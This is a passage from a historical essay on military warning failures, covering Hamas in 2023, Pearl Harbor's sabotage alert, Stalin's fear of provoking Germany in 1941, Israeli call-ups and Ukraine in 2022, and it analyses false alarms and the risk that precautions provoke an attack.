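Israel had another conception fifty years later, this time about Hamas. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had planned for a raid through at most eight points on the border. Hamas came through more than 60, and about 1,200 people died.

As in 1973, someone in a junior position had interpreted an exercise correctly. According to a New York Times report in late 2023, an Israeli signals analyst warned in July of that year that Hamas was practicing the attack plan Israel had obtained the year before. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative." He did not believe Hamas could carry out the plan, and that was enough for him to dismiss the warning, whether or not there had been earlier false alarms.

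On the night of the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said in a joint statement in February 2024 that this had happened before. No invasion had followed on those occasions. Senior officers consulted during the night, and the Shin Bet sent a small team south, but nobody put the border on full alert.

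It was reasonable to give the SIM cards less weight the second or third time they were activated. How much less depended on how often this had happened and what else was going on, and the assumption about Hamas encouraged officers to judge both in a reassuring way. The Associated Press reported from the inquiry that Hamas had come close to launching the attack three times before and had postponed it for unknown reasons. It is not publicly known whether the SIM cards were activated on any of those three occasions, but if they were, officers were treating postponed attacks as proof that the activations meant nothing.

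### How false alarms strengthen an assumption

An assumption and a false alarm can reinforce each other. People who believe the enemy will not attack expect every alarm to pass, and when one does, they take it as evidence that they were right. They then discount the next alarm more heavily, which makes them more likely to be unprepared when it is real.

An alarm that passes without an attack is usually weak evidence against the threat. Suppose analysts are evenly divided between two theories about Egypt. On the first, it will not attack until its air force improves. On the second, it is waiting for a good moment, and each alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real. An alarm passing without an attack is certain under the first theory and 80 percent likely under the second. The odds on the first theory should therefore rise from even to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56 percent. After three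 such alarms, the probability should be about 66 percent. Zeira's admirers treated the single alarm of May 1973 as much stronger evidence than this.

American analysts had a longer series of threats to learn from. Sadat had declared 1971 the "year of decision" and threatened war repeatedly over the next two years. Penney and colleagues say he had "cried wolf" and think it was reasonable to read his threats as bargaining. Analysts could conclude that Sadat bluffed, or that the colleagues who took him seriously had poor judgment. Marchio (2023) reports in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* that Colby's staff blamed a "mind set syndrome" after the war, but also listed analysts' desensitization from long exposure to confrontations as a separate problem.

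Israeli analysts could also have examined what Egypt did after the May alarm ended. Egypt left artillery, bridging equipment and anti-aircraft missiles near the canal, which it had little reason to do if it had been bluffing. But the conception gave analysts no reason to ask whether Egypt had abandoned an attack or only delayed it.

### Can analysts do without assumptions?

Every analyst needs assumptions, because no one can directly observe what a leader like Sadat intends, and a photograph of a tank does not show what its commander intends. The Brookings essay defends preconceptions on these grounds, as a way to fill gaps in the evidence. Its example of good practice is Aharon Yariv, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1967. He believed that Egypt was too tied up in Yemen's civil war to attack Israel and that its build-up was only meant to deter. Yariv relied on an assumption as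 much as Zeira did, but days before the war he changed his assessment because of how Egypt had deployed its air force.

Critics of post-mortems add that investigators identify the bad assumptions with hindsight. The belief that leaders avoid wars they expect to lose is right most of the time, but nobody holds an inquiry when it is right. Analysts who dropped it altogether would raise more false alarms. In February 1975, with the embarrassment of 1973 still fresh, the heads of the American agencies changed an estimate at the last minute to warn that the Arabs might attack Israel within days. One official cabled his superior that the warning rested on erroneous evidence and should be ignored, and no attack came.

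When officials complained that a later post-mortem had used hindsight, Shryock replied, "Of course they had." His reply is a fair defense of holding inquiries, but it does not show that anyone could have identified the bad assumption beforehand. In Israel's case someone could have, because the conception came with conditions, and anyone who knew of Marwan's reports could have checked in August 1973 whether those conditions still held. By then the Scuds had arrived, and Sadat had decided that he could manage without the bombers. Israeli intelligence could have seen that its main reason for ruling out war had gone, even without knowing that war would start on 6 October.

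## Pearl Harbor: readiness for the wrong danger

On 27 November 1941, Washington warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the US Army in Hawaii, that Japan might attack at any moment. Unlike Israeli intelligence in 1973, which dismissed its warnings, Short acted on his. Within half an hour he had put his command on alert against saboteurs, but on 7 December the Japanese attacked by air. This is misdirected readiness, in which someone acts on a warning but prepares for the wrong danger. It is harder to notice than inaction because both the sender and the recipient can believe that the warning has worked.

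Hawaii had gone on full alert in June 1940 for a raid that never came, so Pearl Harbor may also be a case of the cry-wolf effect.

### The alert of June 1940

In May 1940 the United States ordered its fleet to stay at Pearl Harbor to deter Japan. German victories in western Europe then threatened British and French naval power, and American leaders expected to have to move most of the fleet to the Atlantic. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, feared that Japan or the Soviet Union might raid Hawaii or Panama once the ships left. On 17 June he ordered Short's predecessor, Major General Charles Herron, to prepare for a raid.

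*The Reinforcement of Oahu*, a chapter of the Army's official history, describes how Herron manned every observation post and anti-aircraft battery around the clock. Gun crews received live ammunition for the first time, with instructions to fire on foreign planes over restricted areas. Herron dispersed the aircraft on his airfields, and Army planes took over the Navy's dawn patrols near the shore. The fleet's commander had received no such order, but he cooperated and sent some patrols farther out.

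After two days the War Department let Herron start easing the full alert, and a month later it let him relax it as he saw fit. By then President Roosevelt had decided to keep the fleet at Pearl Harbor, which removed the reason for expecting a raid. The Army kept its precautions against sabotage and continued some local air patrols as training.

Herron thought the alert had been good for morale, and it had brought the Army and Navy closer together. In September he assured Marshall that "you need not have this place on your mind at all," though he had asked for more anti-aircraft troops the day before. Nothing here suggests that he resented the false alarm. But the way the alert ended fitted the War Department's belief, held since at least 1935, that nobody would seriously attack Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, while the fleet was free to defend it. Early in 1941 the Japanese admiral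 Isoroku Yamamoto began planning an attack on the fleet itself.

### Two orders compared

Washington worded its warning to Short very differently from its order to Herron.

| | To Herron, 17 June 1940 | To Short, 27 November 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with Japan | Not mentioned | Talks "appear to be terminated to all practical purposes" |
| Danger | "Possible trans-Pacific raid" | "Hostile action possible at any moment," with no place or form given |
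| Action | "Immediately alert complete defensive organization" | "Such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary" |
| First shot | Not mentioned | Japan should "commit the first overt act," but Short need not "jeopardize your defense" |
| Publicity | Avoid "public hysteria" and the curiosity of newspapers and foreign agents | Do not "alarm the civil population or disclose intent" |
| Cover story | "Suggest maneuver basis" | None |
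| Duration | "Until further notice" | None given |
| Reply | Acknowledge | "Report measures taken" |

Herron knew what to expect and what to do about it. Short had to work out both for himself.

The instruction not to alarm civilians matters less than it may seem, because Herron had received a similar instruction and still handed out live ammunition, on the pretext of maneuvers. Short's command had used the same pretext in July 1941, when Washington advised him to take "appropriate precautionary measures" just before the United States froze Japanese assets. According to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a later chapter of the same history, he ordered a full alert, and his chief of staff told reporters that the troops were going on maneuvers for ten days.

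The 1941 message was muddled partly because of how officials drafted it. *Critical Period*, part of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 report, reconstructs the drafting. Marshall was away in North Carolina, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson went over the text with General Leonard Gerow, the head of war planning, and Admiral Harold Stark, the Navy's chief. An early version said that negotiations "have been terminated," but they softened this after Stimson telephoned the secretary of state. Roosevelt wanted Japan to fire first. Gerow or one of his officers then added the sentence about not jeopardizing the defense, to leave the commanders free to act. Gerow testified that nobody had discussed whether the instructions might seem to conflict.

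The message was also written chiefly for General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, with slightly altered versions sent elsewhere. MacArthur was partly responsible for reconnaissance, so ordering him to conduct it made sense. In Hawaii, long-range reconnaissance was the Navy's job. Short concluded that whoever wrote the message had forgotten this, but he did not ask.

The Navy's warning left less doubt about war than the Army's. The Chief of Naval Operations (1941) told his fleet commanders the same day that his dispatch "is to be considered a war warning." But he expected landings in the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula or Borneo, all thousands of miles from Hawaii. This gave Short less reason than the Army's message had to think that war would start in Hawaii. He later remembered seeing the Navy's message, but not that it had influenced him.

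### Three levels of alert

Short's staff had drafted a scheme of three alerts in July 1941, and he issued the final version on 5 November:

1. Alert No. 1 was for sabotage and unrest, with no threat from outside.
2. Alert No. 2 was for an attack by aircraft or ships. It added armed fighters, anti-aircraft guns ready to fire, long-range reconnaissance and a working air-warning center.
3. Alert No. 3 was for invasion, and sent all the defenders to their battle positions.

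Herron's 1940 alert had been closest to No. 2. Short consulted only his chief of staff and chose No. 1, which put 30 officers and 1,012 men from his two infantry divisions on guard. His only addition was to order the radar stations to operate from four to seven each morning, when a carrier attack was most likely according to earlier studies. Richey (1988), in *Lieutenant General Walter C. Short*, notes that Short did not explain the new hours to anyone. The radar crews assumed that he wanted to save wear on the equipment.

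### How guarding the aircraft exposed them

Under Alert No. 1, crews parked aircraft as close together as possible so that fewer men could guard them against saboteurs approaching on foot. This left the aircraft vulnerable to an air raid, because one bomb could destroy several planes and a fighter could strafe a whole row in a single pass.

According to *Hawaiian Air Force*, a history of the Army's air units on the islands, several commanders wanted to disperse their planes, but their chief, Major General Frederick Martin, sided with Short. Martin had orders to improve relations between the services and tended to put harmony first. In the U.S. Army's *Pearl Harbor Day*, a veteran recalls that on the morning before the attack his base commander, Colonel Flood, asked to move the planes into about 100 earthen shelters around the airfield. Flood's superiors refused because they did not have enough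 guards for scattered aircraft.

Units handled ammunition the same way during the alert. At Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, crews took the rounds out of the planes, and even out of the machine-gun belts, and stored them in one hangar. The Japanese hit that hangar and destroyed most of the rounds. Much of the anti-aircraft ammunition was in boxes far from the guns.

These precautions also made a last-minute warning nearly useless. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, a radar crew that had stayed on past seven for extra training detected aircraft about 137 miles to the north. The officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland. Richey estimates that with no mistakes, the Army would have had about 45 minutes' warning, but its fighters were on four hours' notice. In an exercise on 12 November, with the warning center staffed, interceptors had been in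 the air within six minutes. Exercises were easier because the staff knew that a mock raid was coming, but the fighters' slower response time on the day of the attack was mostly due to the lower level of alert.

### The reply that nobody questioned

Short reported to Washington at once: "Report department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." He cited the warning by its number, so a careful reader could have seen that he had responded to the threat of war only by guarding against sabotage.

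Three senior offices in Washington handled Short's reply. Stimson wrote "Noted" and his initials on it, Gerow initialed it, and it bore a stamp from Marshall's office but not Marshall's initials. It was in the file behind MacArthur's reply, which Marshall had initialed. Marshall testified that he did not remember Short's reply but presumed he had seen it. Commanders in the Philippines, Panama and the western United States had received similar warnings and all reported stronger measures than Alert No. 1, but nobody seems to have asked why Hawaii was different.

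Short took Washington's silence on his report as approval. He told the board he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it," because Washington had much more information than he did. Two more messages stressing sabotage arrived on 28 November, and he mistook them for answers to his report. Washington had also sent a sabotage warning on the 27th, but Short chose his alert before he saw it, so the messages only confirmed a choice he had already made.

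The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review by Under Secretary Edwin Dorn, describes a similar misunderstanding. The commanders in Hawaii counted on Washington to tell them if the islands became a target. Officials in Washington thought they had already said enough to make the commanders vigilant, and did not check what the commanders were doing.

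### Was it the cry-wolf effect?

The 1940 alarm is unlikely to have made Short less responsive to later warnings. He took command in February 1941, so he had not lived through it, and Herron, who had, spoke well of it. It also did not stop Short from ordering a full alert in July 1941.

The July alert is a better candidate, because it involved the same commander and the same source of warning. Short turned out his whole force in July, when Washington did not expect Japan to retaliate at once, but chose the lowest level of alert in November, when Washington said an attack was possible at any moment. Nothing had happened in between, and the Army had even helped to discredit the Navy's warning of 16 October, which mentioned a possible attack on the United States, by advising Short days later that "no abrupt change in Japanese foreign policy appears imminent."

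When investigators first asked Short to explain himself, he said that he feared sabotage most, that he had no information about an attack from outside, and that a higher alert made it "impossible to do any orderly training." He did not mention false alarms. Testimony after a disaster is usually self-serving, and blaming Washington for earlier false alarms would have helped his defense, so the omission is more telling. His complaint about training may reflect what he had learned in July, but that lesson would have been about the disruption a full alert causes, and someone who trusted Washington completely could have drawn it too.

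Congress's investigators looked at the 1940 alert, and the *Index of Exhibits* from their 1945 and 1946 hearings lists two sets of papers on it. The comparison with 1940 shows how plainly Washington could write an order, whether or not the earlier alarm had made anyone complacent.

The precautions against sabotage are the best evidence against a simple cry-wolf explanation. The Army kept them when it relaxed the alert of 1940, and Short kept round-the-clock guards when he called off the alert of July 1941. If false alarms alone wore down readiness, they should have worn down these precautions too. Officers were already sure of the danger of sabotage, so they kept believing in it through repeated warnings, even though Short's intelligence staff knew of nothing any resident had done to suggest that sabotage was coming.

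### Why Short feared sabotage more

About 37 percent of Hawaii's 423,000 people were of Japanese descent, and more than three quarters of those were American-born citizens. Most officers nevertheless assumed that many of them would commit sabotage in a war unless the military kept close control. Marshall testified soon after the attack that he too had "fully anticipated a terrific effort to cripple everything out there by sabotage."

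Officials had already considered the danger of an air raid, however. In January 1941 the secretary of the Navy had ranked bombing first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor and sabotage third. In the spring Martin and his Navy counterpart, Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, predicted a dawn attack by carrier planes before any declaration of war. By autumn almost everyone had shifted their attention to the Philippines and Southeast Asia. On the morning of 27 November, hours before the warning arrived, Short attended a meeting where Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, asked his war-plans officer about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu. The officer answered "none," and no one disagreed.

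That meeting was held to discuss sending about half of Short's effective fighters to Midway and Wake, islands far to the west. Kimmel took the request as a sign that Washington did not expect an attack on Oahu, and Short had good reason to do the same. American bombers on their way to the Philippines were also landing in Hawaii unarmed.

Divided command made this confidence harder to correct. Short depended on the Navy to find an approaching fleet and assumed it was looking. He played golf with Kimmel every other weekend but thought it improper to question an admiral about his patrols. Kimmel had about 50 long-range patrol planes but was saving them for the war, and only three of those based on Oahu were in the air when the attack came. On 2 December he learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but he did not tell Short.

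The wording of the message seems to have mattered less than these beliefs. Commanders elsewhere received similarly worded messages and reported doing more, though they faced different dangers. A clearer order would still have made a difference, because Short could hardly have answered with Alert No. 1 if Marshall had repeated the words he sent Herron.

Short had reason to worry that a full alert would interrupt training. He was preparing bomber crews for the Philippines, and the warning gave no date on which the alert could end. But he seems to have compared the dangers mainly by how likely they were, when he should also have considered how much damage each could do. If an air raid would do 50 times as much harm as sabotage, and the two precautions take equal effort and work equally well, guarding against sabotage first makes sense only if sabotage is more than 50 times as likely. The Army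 taught its officers something close to this, and Short himself answered "The worst" when asked what kind of enemy action a commander should prepare for.

Copple's explanation, that Kimmel and Short were waiting for an unambiguous warning, doesn't quite fit Short, who acted at once and thought he had done enough. Wohlstetter's account of signals lost in noise fits officials in Washington better than it fits Short, because they had decoded Japanese messages that he never saw, including orders to agents in Hawaii to report exactly where ships lay in the harbor.

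### The dispute over blame

The Army removed Short from command on 16 December 1941. In January 1942 a commission led by Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts found him and Kimmel derelict in their duty, and the Army made Short retire at a lower rank. Later inquiries blamed the two commanders less and Washington more. The Army board called the warning of 27 November "entirely inadequate" as an account of the crisis, but said this did not excuse Short. The congressional committee of 1946 attributed the commanders' failures to errors of judgment rather than dereliction.

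*The War Reaches America*, a chapter from another of the Army's official histories, divides the responsibility similarly. Officials in Washington misjudged Japan's intentions, kept useful intelligence from Hawaii and did not adequately inspect its defenses in person. But they had sent enough information for anyone to assume that Hawaii was on guard, and Short did not make the best use of the forces he had.

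The families of Short and Kimmel later asked the government to restore the men's wartime ranks. Dorn advised against it in 1995. He agreed that responsibility "should be broadly shared," but thought both commanders had known enough to be more vigilant. He believed a higher alert might not have stopped the raid but could have reduced the losses, which came to 2,403 dead and more than 100 aircraft.

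Short is most open to criticism for his choice of alert, because the warning left the measures to him and he had a plan for air attack ready to use. His conduct afterward is easier to defend. He told Washington the same day what he had done, and a detailed second report reached Marshall's office on 1 December, six days before the attack. Washington could have changed the alert with one telegram in reply.

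## The fear that precautions will provoke an attack

Short's orders in November 1941 asked him to let Japan fire first, but they left him free to man his guns. On the Soviet border five months earlier, Stalin had refused his generals even that until the last night, because he feared that Germany would treat it as a provocation. The reasoning behind such refusals runs roughly as follows:

1. The enemy has not decided to attack.
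2. If we mobilize, it will think we are about to attack.
3. That belief would make it attack first.
4. So we are safer waiting.

The cost-loss rule assumes that a precaution does not change the chance of attack, so it ignores the danger of provocation. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 units if a country is unprepared and 50 if it has mobilized, and mobilizing costs 1 unit. If the chance of attack without mobilizing is 10 percent, the average loss from waiting is 10 units. Mobilizing still gives a lower average loss unless it raises the chance of attack above 18 percent. If the chance without mobilizing is above 51 percent, mobilizing is better even if it makes the attack certain. Fear of provocation is therefore a good reason to wait when war is unlikely, but it becomes a poor one after many credible warnings.

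### When the premises hold

The second premise describes what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The dilemma is worse when others can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending. A frightened state attacks first only if it expects to gain by doing so. If defending is easier, it does better to strengthen its defenses and wait, and its neighbors can do the same without alarming anyone.

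The third premise is that fear leads to an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder and a burglar, both armed, who would each prefer that nobody fired. Each may shoot because he fears the other will, and he may fear that because he knows the other is afraid too. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other until two sensible people shot.

In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised -0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, for example through error or madness. If both chances are below 50 percent, neither side chooses to attack, but if either is higher, both do. Mutual fear does not build gradually, because each player can see whether the other has enough reason to attack. The threshold falls as surprise becomes more valuable.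 If a surprise attack were worth 0.9 to the attacker and -0.9 to the victim, the threshold would be 10 percent.

If two armed men each become more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened, their fear can keep growing even though neither wants a fight. A mobilization is therefore most dangerous when the enemy is nervous or believes that whoever strikes first will win.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the best case for the argument that precautions can provoke an attack. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and Russia prepared to support Serbia. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilization on the 29th, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day. Germany demanded that Russia stop and declared war on 1 August. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so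 every day of Russian mobilization made the plan less likely to work.

According to Jervis, both sides believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed it. The same countries did not have this problem at sea. Submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected ships in port, so the navies prepared to defend themselves and felt no pressure to strike first.

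The first premise is harder to establish for 1914. If German leaders already wanted a war, Russia's mobilization was more an excuse than a reason. Jervis thinks the dispute over their motives is partly misleading, since they saw attack as the best way both to expand and to avoid decline. They were wrong about the advantage of attacking, as trenches and machine guns soon showed. Jervis suggests that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

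British and French leaders believed that better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, so when Germany rearmed in the 1930s, they worried that a strong reaction might start another unnecessary war. Their restraint would have worked if Germany had been content with its borders, but Hitler wanted to expand them.

### The German invasion of the Soviet Union

Hitler signed the directive for Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union, on 18 December 1940. Within about two weeks, Soviet intelligence was sending Stalin precise information about German intentions, according to *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a Stalin biography. Churchill, Roosevelt and the German ambassador in Moscow also warned him. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of David Murphy's book of the same name, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings during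 1940 and 1941.

Some of the warnings gave dates that passed without an attack. Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* includes a December 1940 report by the agent Rudolf von Scheliha that Hitler would declare war in March 1941. Other sources said mid-May, which was a reasonable forecast because Hitler had told his forces to be ready by 15 May and only later settled on 22 June.

The missed dates may have made Stalin more skeptical, but he was already skeptical before most of them had passed. On 20 March 1941 his head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, advised him to treat reports of war that spring as disinformation from the British or perhaps the Germans. Stalin was sure that Hitler would not turn east until he had dealt with Britain. The New York Sun's *Stalin's Bad Days* reports that he mentioned "other sources" when people asked how he knew, and that Murphy's guess is that he meant private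 assurances from Hitler.

Murphy prints two secret letters to Stalin in which Hitler explains why so many German troops were in the east. He says they were there to stay out of range of British bombers and to help hide his plans to invade Britain. He promises "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack the Soviet Union. In Murphy's version, the second letter also asks Stalin to show restraint if a disobedient German general provokes a clash. If the letter is genuine, Hitler was exploiting Stalin's fear of provocation to keep the Soviet army still. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss, but HistoryNet's reviewer thinks Murphy's brief discussion of them "raises more questions than it answers."

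German deception also encouraged rumors that Hitler would make demands before he attacked. An ultimatum would have given Stalin time to negotiate or mobilize, so expecting one made delay seem less risky, much as the promise of 48 hours' notice did in Israel in 1973. But Germany had invaded Yugoslavia that April without an ultimatum.

### Orders not to provoke

Soviet forces let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into the country and let German soldiers cross the border to gather intelligence. In early June the commander of the Kiev military district moved some troops into forward positions, and Moscow made him pull them back. On 13 June Defense Commissar Semyon Timoshenko asked permission to put the border troops on alert. Stalin did not give it, and the next day the Soviet news agency announced that rumors of a German attack were baseless.

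Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled that when he and Timoshenko asked again, Stalin replied, "That means war!" Zhukov wrote this after Stalin's death and had his own reputation to protect, but the orders from that month support his account.

Stalin did permit some less visible measures. That spring the army called up about 800,000 reservists, ostensibly for training, and began moving several armies west. He evidently thought war was possible, but he ruled out any measure he expected the Germans to notice and resent.

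On the evening of 21 June, after a German deserter reported that the attack would come at dawn, Stalin let Timoshenko and Zhukov send an order to the border districts. They warned that Germany might attack on the 22nd or 23rd, and told units to man the border fortifications and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn. They also told units not to respond to provocations and to take no other measures without special permission. The general staff finished sending the order at about half past midnight. The invasion began about three hours later, before many units had received it. Units that had received it still had to decide whether the shelling was a provocation or the start of a war.

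By the official Soviet count, Germany destroyed about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, some 800 of them on the ground. German troops encircled whole armies and had taken around three million prisoners by the end of the year. An alert a week earlier would not have saved most of these men, because Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of the army's best officers and stationed much of the army too close to the border.

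That deployment made little sense for defense, and a former Soviet officer writing as Viktor Suvorov has argued that Stalin was planning an attack of his own. Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), interprets it as a show of force. On either reading, Stalin had taken a precaution that Germany could mistake for a threat while refusing others, such as dispersing aircraft, that Germany could hardly mistake for one.

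The German high command was not afraid of a Soviet attack. Steury quotes Franz Halder, the army chief of staff: "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking." Hitler had decided to invade, and in 1942 he told Finland's military leader that he would have done so even if he had known how many tanks the Soviet Union had. A Soviet alert would therefore probably not have provoked or deterred him, but it would have reduced the damage.

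### Three explanations of Stalin's mistake

Historians disagree about why Stalin held his view for so long. Barton Whaley, in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), emphasized German deception. He thought Wohlstetter's account of signals lost in noise did not fit this case, because the Germans had given Stalin a clear but false answer, that an ultimatum would come first. Whaley had far less access to Soviet documents than later historians.

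Gorodetsky emphasizes Stalin's own plans more. In the roundtable by Pons and colleagues, he says that Stalin was preparing for a peace conference he expected by 1942, and took the German build-up as pressure before negotiations. British intelligence interpreted it the same way until the end of May 1941. That month Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew alone to Britain to propose peace, which increased Stalin's fear of a deal between Britain and Germany. Stalin also knew that Churchill badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war. In Moscow "provocation" could therefore mean a British warning intended to start a war, as well as a Soviet alert that might start one by accident. Someone who suspects warnings of being provocations can take each new one as further evidence of a plot.

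Murphy, a retired CIA officer, argues that the intelligence services did their job and that the disaster came from Stalin's personality, his errors of judgment and the system he had built. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence before Golikov, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. Golikov, who suppressed or altered reports that Stalin would not like, prospered.

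Gorodetsky's explanation is most convincing for the spring, when British analysts with no reason to flatter Stalin made the same mistake. It is less convincing for June, because by then the British had changed their minds and Stalin had not. Murphy explains this difference better, since few people in Moscow dared to challenge Stalin's view. But Steury thinks Murphy counts too many things as warnings, including German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

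### Two Israeli call-ups

An Israeli drill in 1959 showed how easily neighbors can misread a mobilization. At 9 p.m. on 1 April, national radio announced a general call-up of the reserves in nine languages, without saying that it was an exercise. Foreign stations were reporting the news within fifteen minutes. Syria began moving troops toward the border, and other Arab states readied theirs. At 11 p.m., broadcasters explained that it had been a test. Two generals lost their posts, but nobody attacked. The second premise of the provocation argument held that night but the third did not, although two hours is too short for a strong test.

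Israel was much quieter ten months later. In February 1960 Egypt received false reports that Israel was about to attack Syria, and secretly moved its army into the Sinai. Israeli intelligence heard of the move early, but leaders put off reconnaissance flights because they feared raising tension. They learned the full extent of the deployment only on 24 February, a week after it began. "We've been caught with our pants down," wrote Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of operations. About 500 Egyptian tanks and tank destroyers faced 20 to 30 Israeli tanks.

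Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion refused the army's request for a large mobilization but let it call up 7,000 reservists. Four regular brigades moved south in an operation code-named Rotem. Censors kept the alert out of the newspapers, and diplomats told the United States and the United Nations that Israel had no plans to attack. Nearly all the reservists were home by 5 March, and Egypt began to withdraw four days later.

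Egypt does not seem to have been planning an attack, so Ben-Gurion's restraint may not be what kept the peace. Still, he had good reason to hold back. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said publicly that he expected an Israeli attack at any minute, and a general call-up would have seemed to prove him right. Delaying the flights was a worse decision, because when Israel finally sent a plane, Egypt told the United Nations about it but did not file a complaint.

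### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. In April it announced that they were returning to base, but it left much of their equipment behind, as Egypt had after its exercise in the spring of 1973. The build-up resumed that autumn, and American officials warned President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russia planned to invade.

Zelensky doubted the warnings of a Russian invasion because Russia had made threats before, according to Babel's *How the international media covered the Russo-Ukrainian war, August 16*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, but he may also have had little detailed evidence. His foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that detailed intelligence arrived only a few days before the invasion, but several American officials said they had shared it from the beginning.

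In August 2022, Zelensky defended his decision not to prepare the public in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, by the Post's Isabelle Khurshudyan. He said that if he had told people the previous October to save money and store food, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month, people would have fled, and Russia would then have taken the country in three days. He also refused to move his government out of Kyiv in order to avoid panic, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelensky refused to leave Kyiv before war, tried to prevent panic* reports. Like Stalin, he thought precautions could bring on the disaster they were supposed to prevent, though Stalin feared Germany's reaction and Zelensky feared that of his own citizens.

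His figure looks too high. He told Khurshudyan that the invasion itself was costing the economy between $5 billion and $7 billion a month, so he was assuming that a warning would do as much economic damage as a war. Staying silent did not keep the money in the country either. By his account, Ukrainians withdrew tens of billions of dollars in deposits over the winter.

The interview angered many Ukrainians. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that people described what they would have done differently had they known, and that some public figures held Zelensky partly responsible for the atrocities that followed. Zelensky had said in the interview that the people who stayed stopped the Russians. If that is true, the state benefited from keeping families in places that some of them would have chosen to leave. A public warning would have let each family decide how much risk to accept.

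Zelensky's stronger complaint was that the warnings came without the weapons he had asked for, which left Ukraine less able to act on them.

None of this justified delaying military measures that the public would barely notice. Ukraine did move many of its aircraft and air-defense batteries shortly before the invasion, and some of the first Russian missiles hit empty positions. Zelensky began calling up reservists on 22 February, two days before the attack.

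### Precautions that are hard to mistake for an attack

The safest precautions are the ones that would be of little use to an attacker.

| Precaution | Use to an attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manning fortifications and anti-aircraft guns | Almost none | Stalin refused until the last night |
| Dispersing and hiding aircraft | Little, since scattered planes are harder to launch together | Ukraine did it in 2022 |
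| Reconnaissance flights | Some, since an attacker needs targets | Israel delayed them in 1960 |
| Calling up reserves | Considerable | Israel did it publicly in 1959, quietly in 1960 |
| Massing tanks at the border | Great | Egypt did it in 1960 |

Governments have recognized this distinction. Jervis notes that when the United States agreed in 1922 not to fortify its Pacific islands, it refused to include Hawaii because the defenses there did not threaten Japan. By the same logic, Short could have manned every anti-aircraft gun on Oahu in 1941 without giving Japan a reason to attack.

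A country can also gain from being visibly unable to attack by surprise. In one of Schelling's examples, one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking when it should not, which gives the other side a reason to strike first. The first side knows this, so both attack. If the second side plainly could not achieve surprise, it would have no reason to strike, and neither would choose war. On 30 July 1914, France tried something similar by ordering its troops to stay about ten kilometers from the border. Germany attacked anyway, because its plan did not depend on what France did.

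Defensive measures do not prove that a country is peaceful, however. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defense has the advantage, every state adopts defensive forces, so having them reveals little about a state's motives. But a government that mans its forts only needs to avoid giving the enemy a new reason to strike, not to convince the enemy of its good intentions.

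Some precautions that look harmless can still alarm an enemy because of their timing. The Soviet Union flew families out of Egypt and Syria in October 1973 to keep them safe, and Israeli officers rightly saw this as a sign of war. Nuclear weapons make the problem worse, because sheltering civilians or dispersing bombers can look like preparation to survive retaliation for a first strike. Soviet leaders' fears in 1983 suggest that even an exercise may cause alarm. Calling a mobilization an exercise does little to reassure an enemy, since Egypt used that story to hide its preparations for a real attack.

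Telling the enemy what is happening may help more. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that a country could improve its own defenses by cooperating with a potential enemy on safeguards against surprise attack. He also wanted forces that could survive a first strike. He explained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that these would help guard against wars that begin with a false alarm. A country with such forces can wait for better evidence before it retaliates.

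A first strike is the only response to a warning that an enemy cannot see as a precaution, and it turns a false alarm into a war. *The strategy of conflict* describes a warning system that mistakes a seagull for a bomber and causes an attack on an innocent country. Leaders can reject a first strike and still prepare, as Israel did on the morning of 6 October 1973, when it called up its reserves but did not let its air force strike first. Stalin had the same choice on 13 June 1941. Soviet crews could have spent the next nine days dispersing and hiding their aircraft, which would have given Germany very little to complain about.

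## Able Archer 83 and the danger of over-reading indicators

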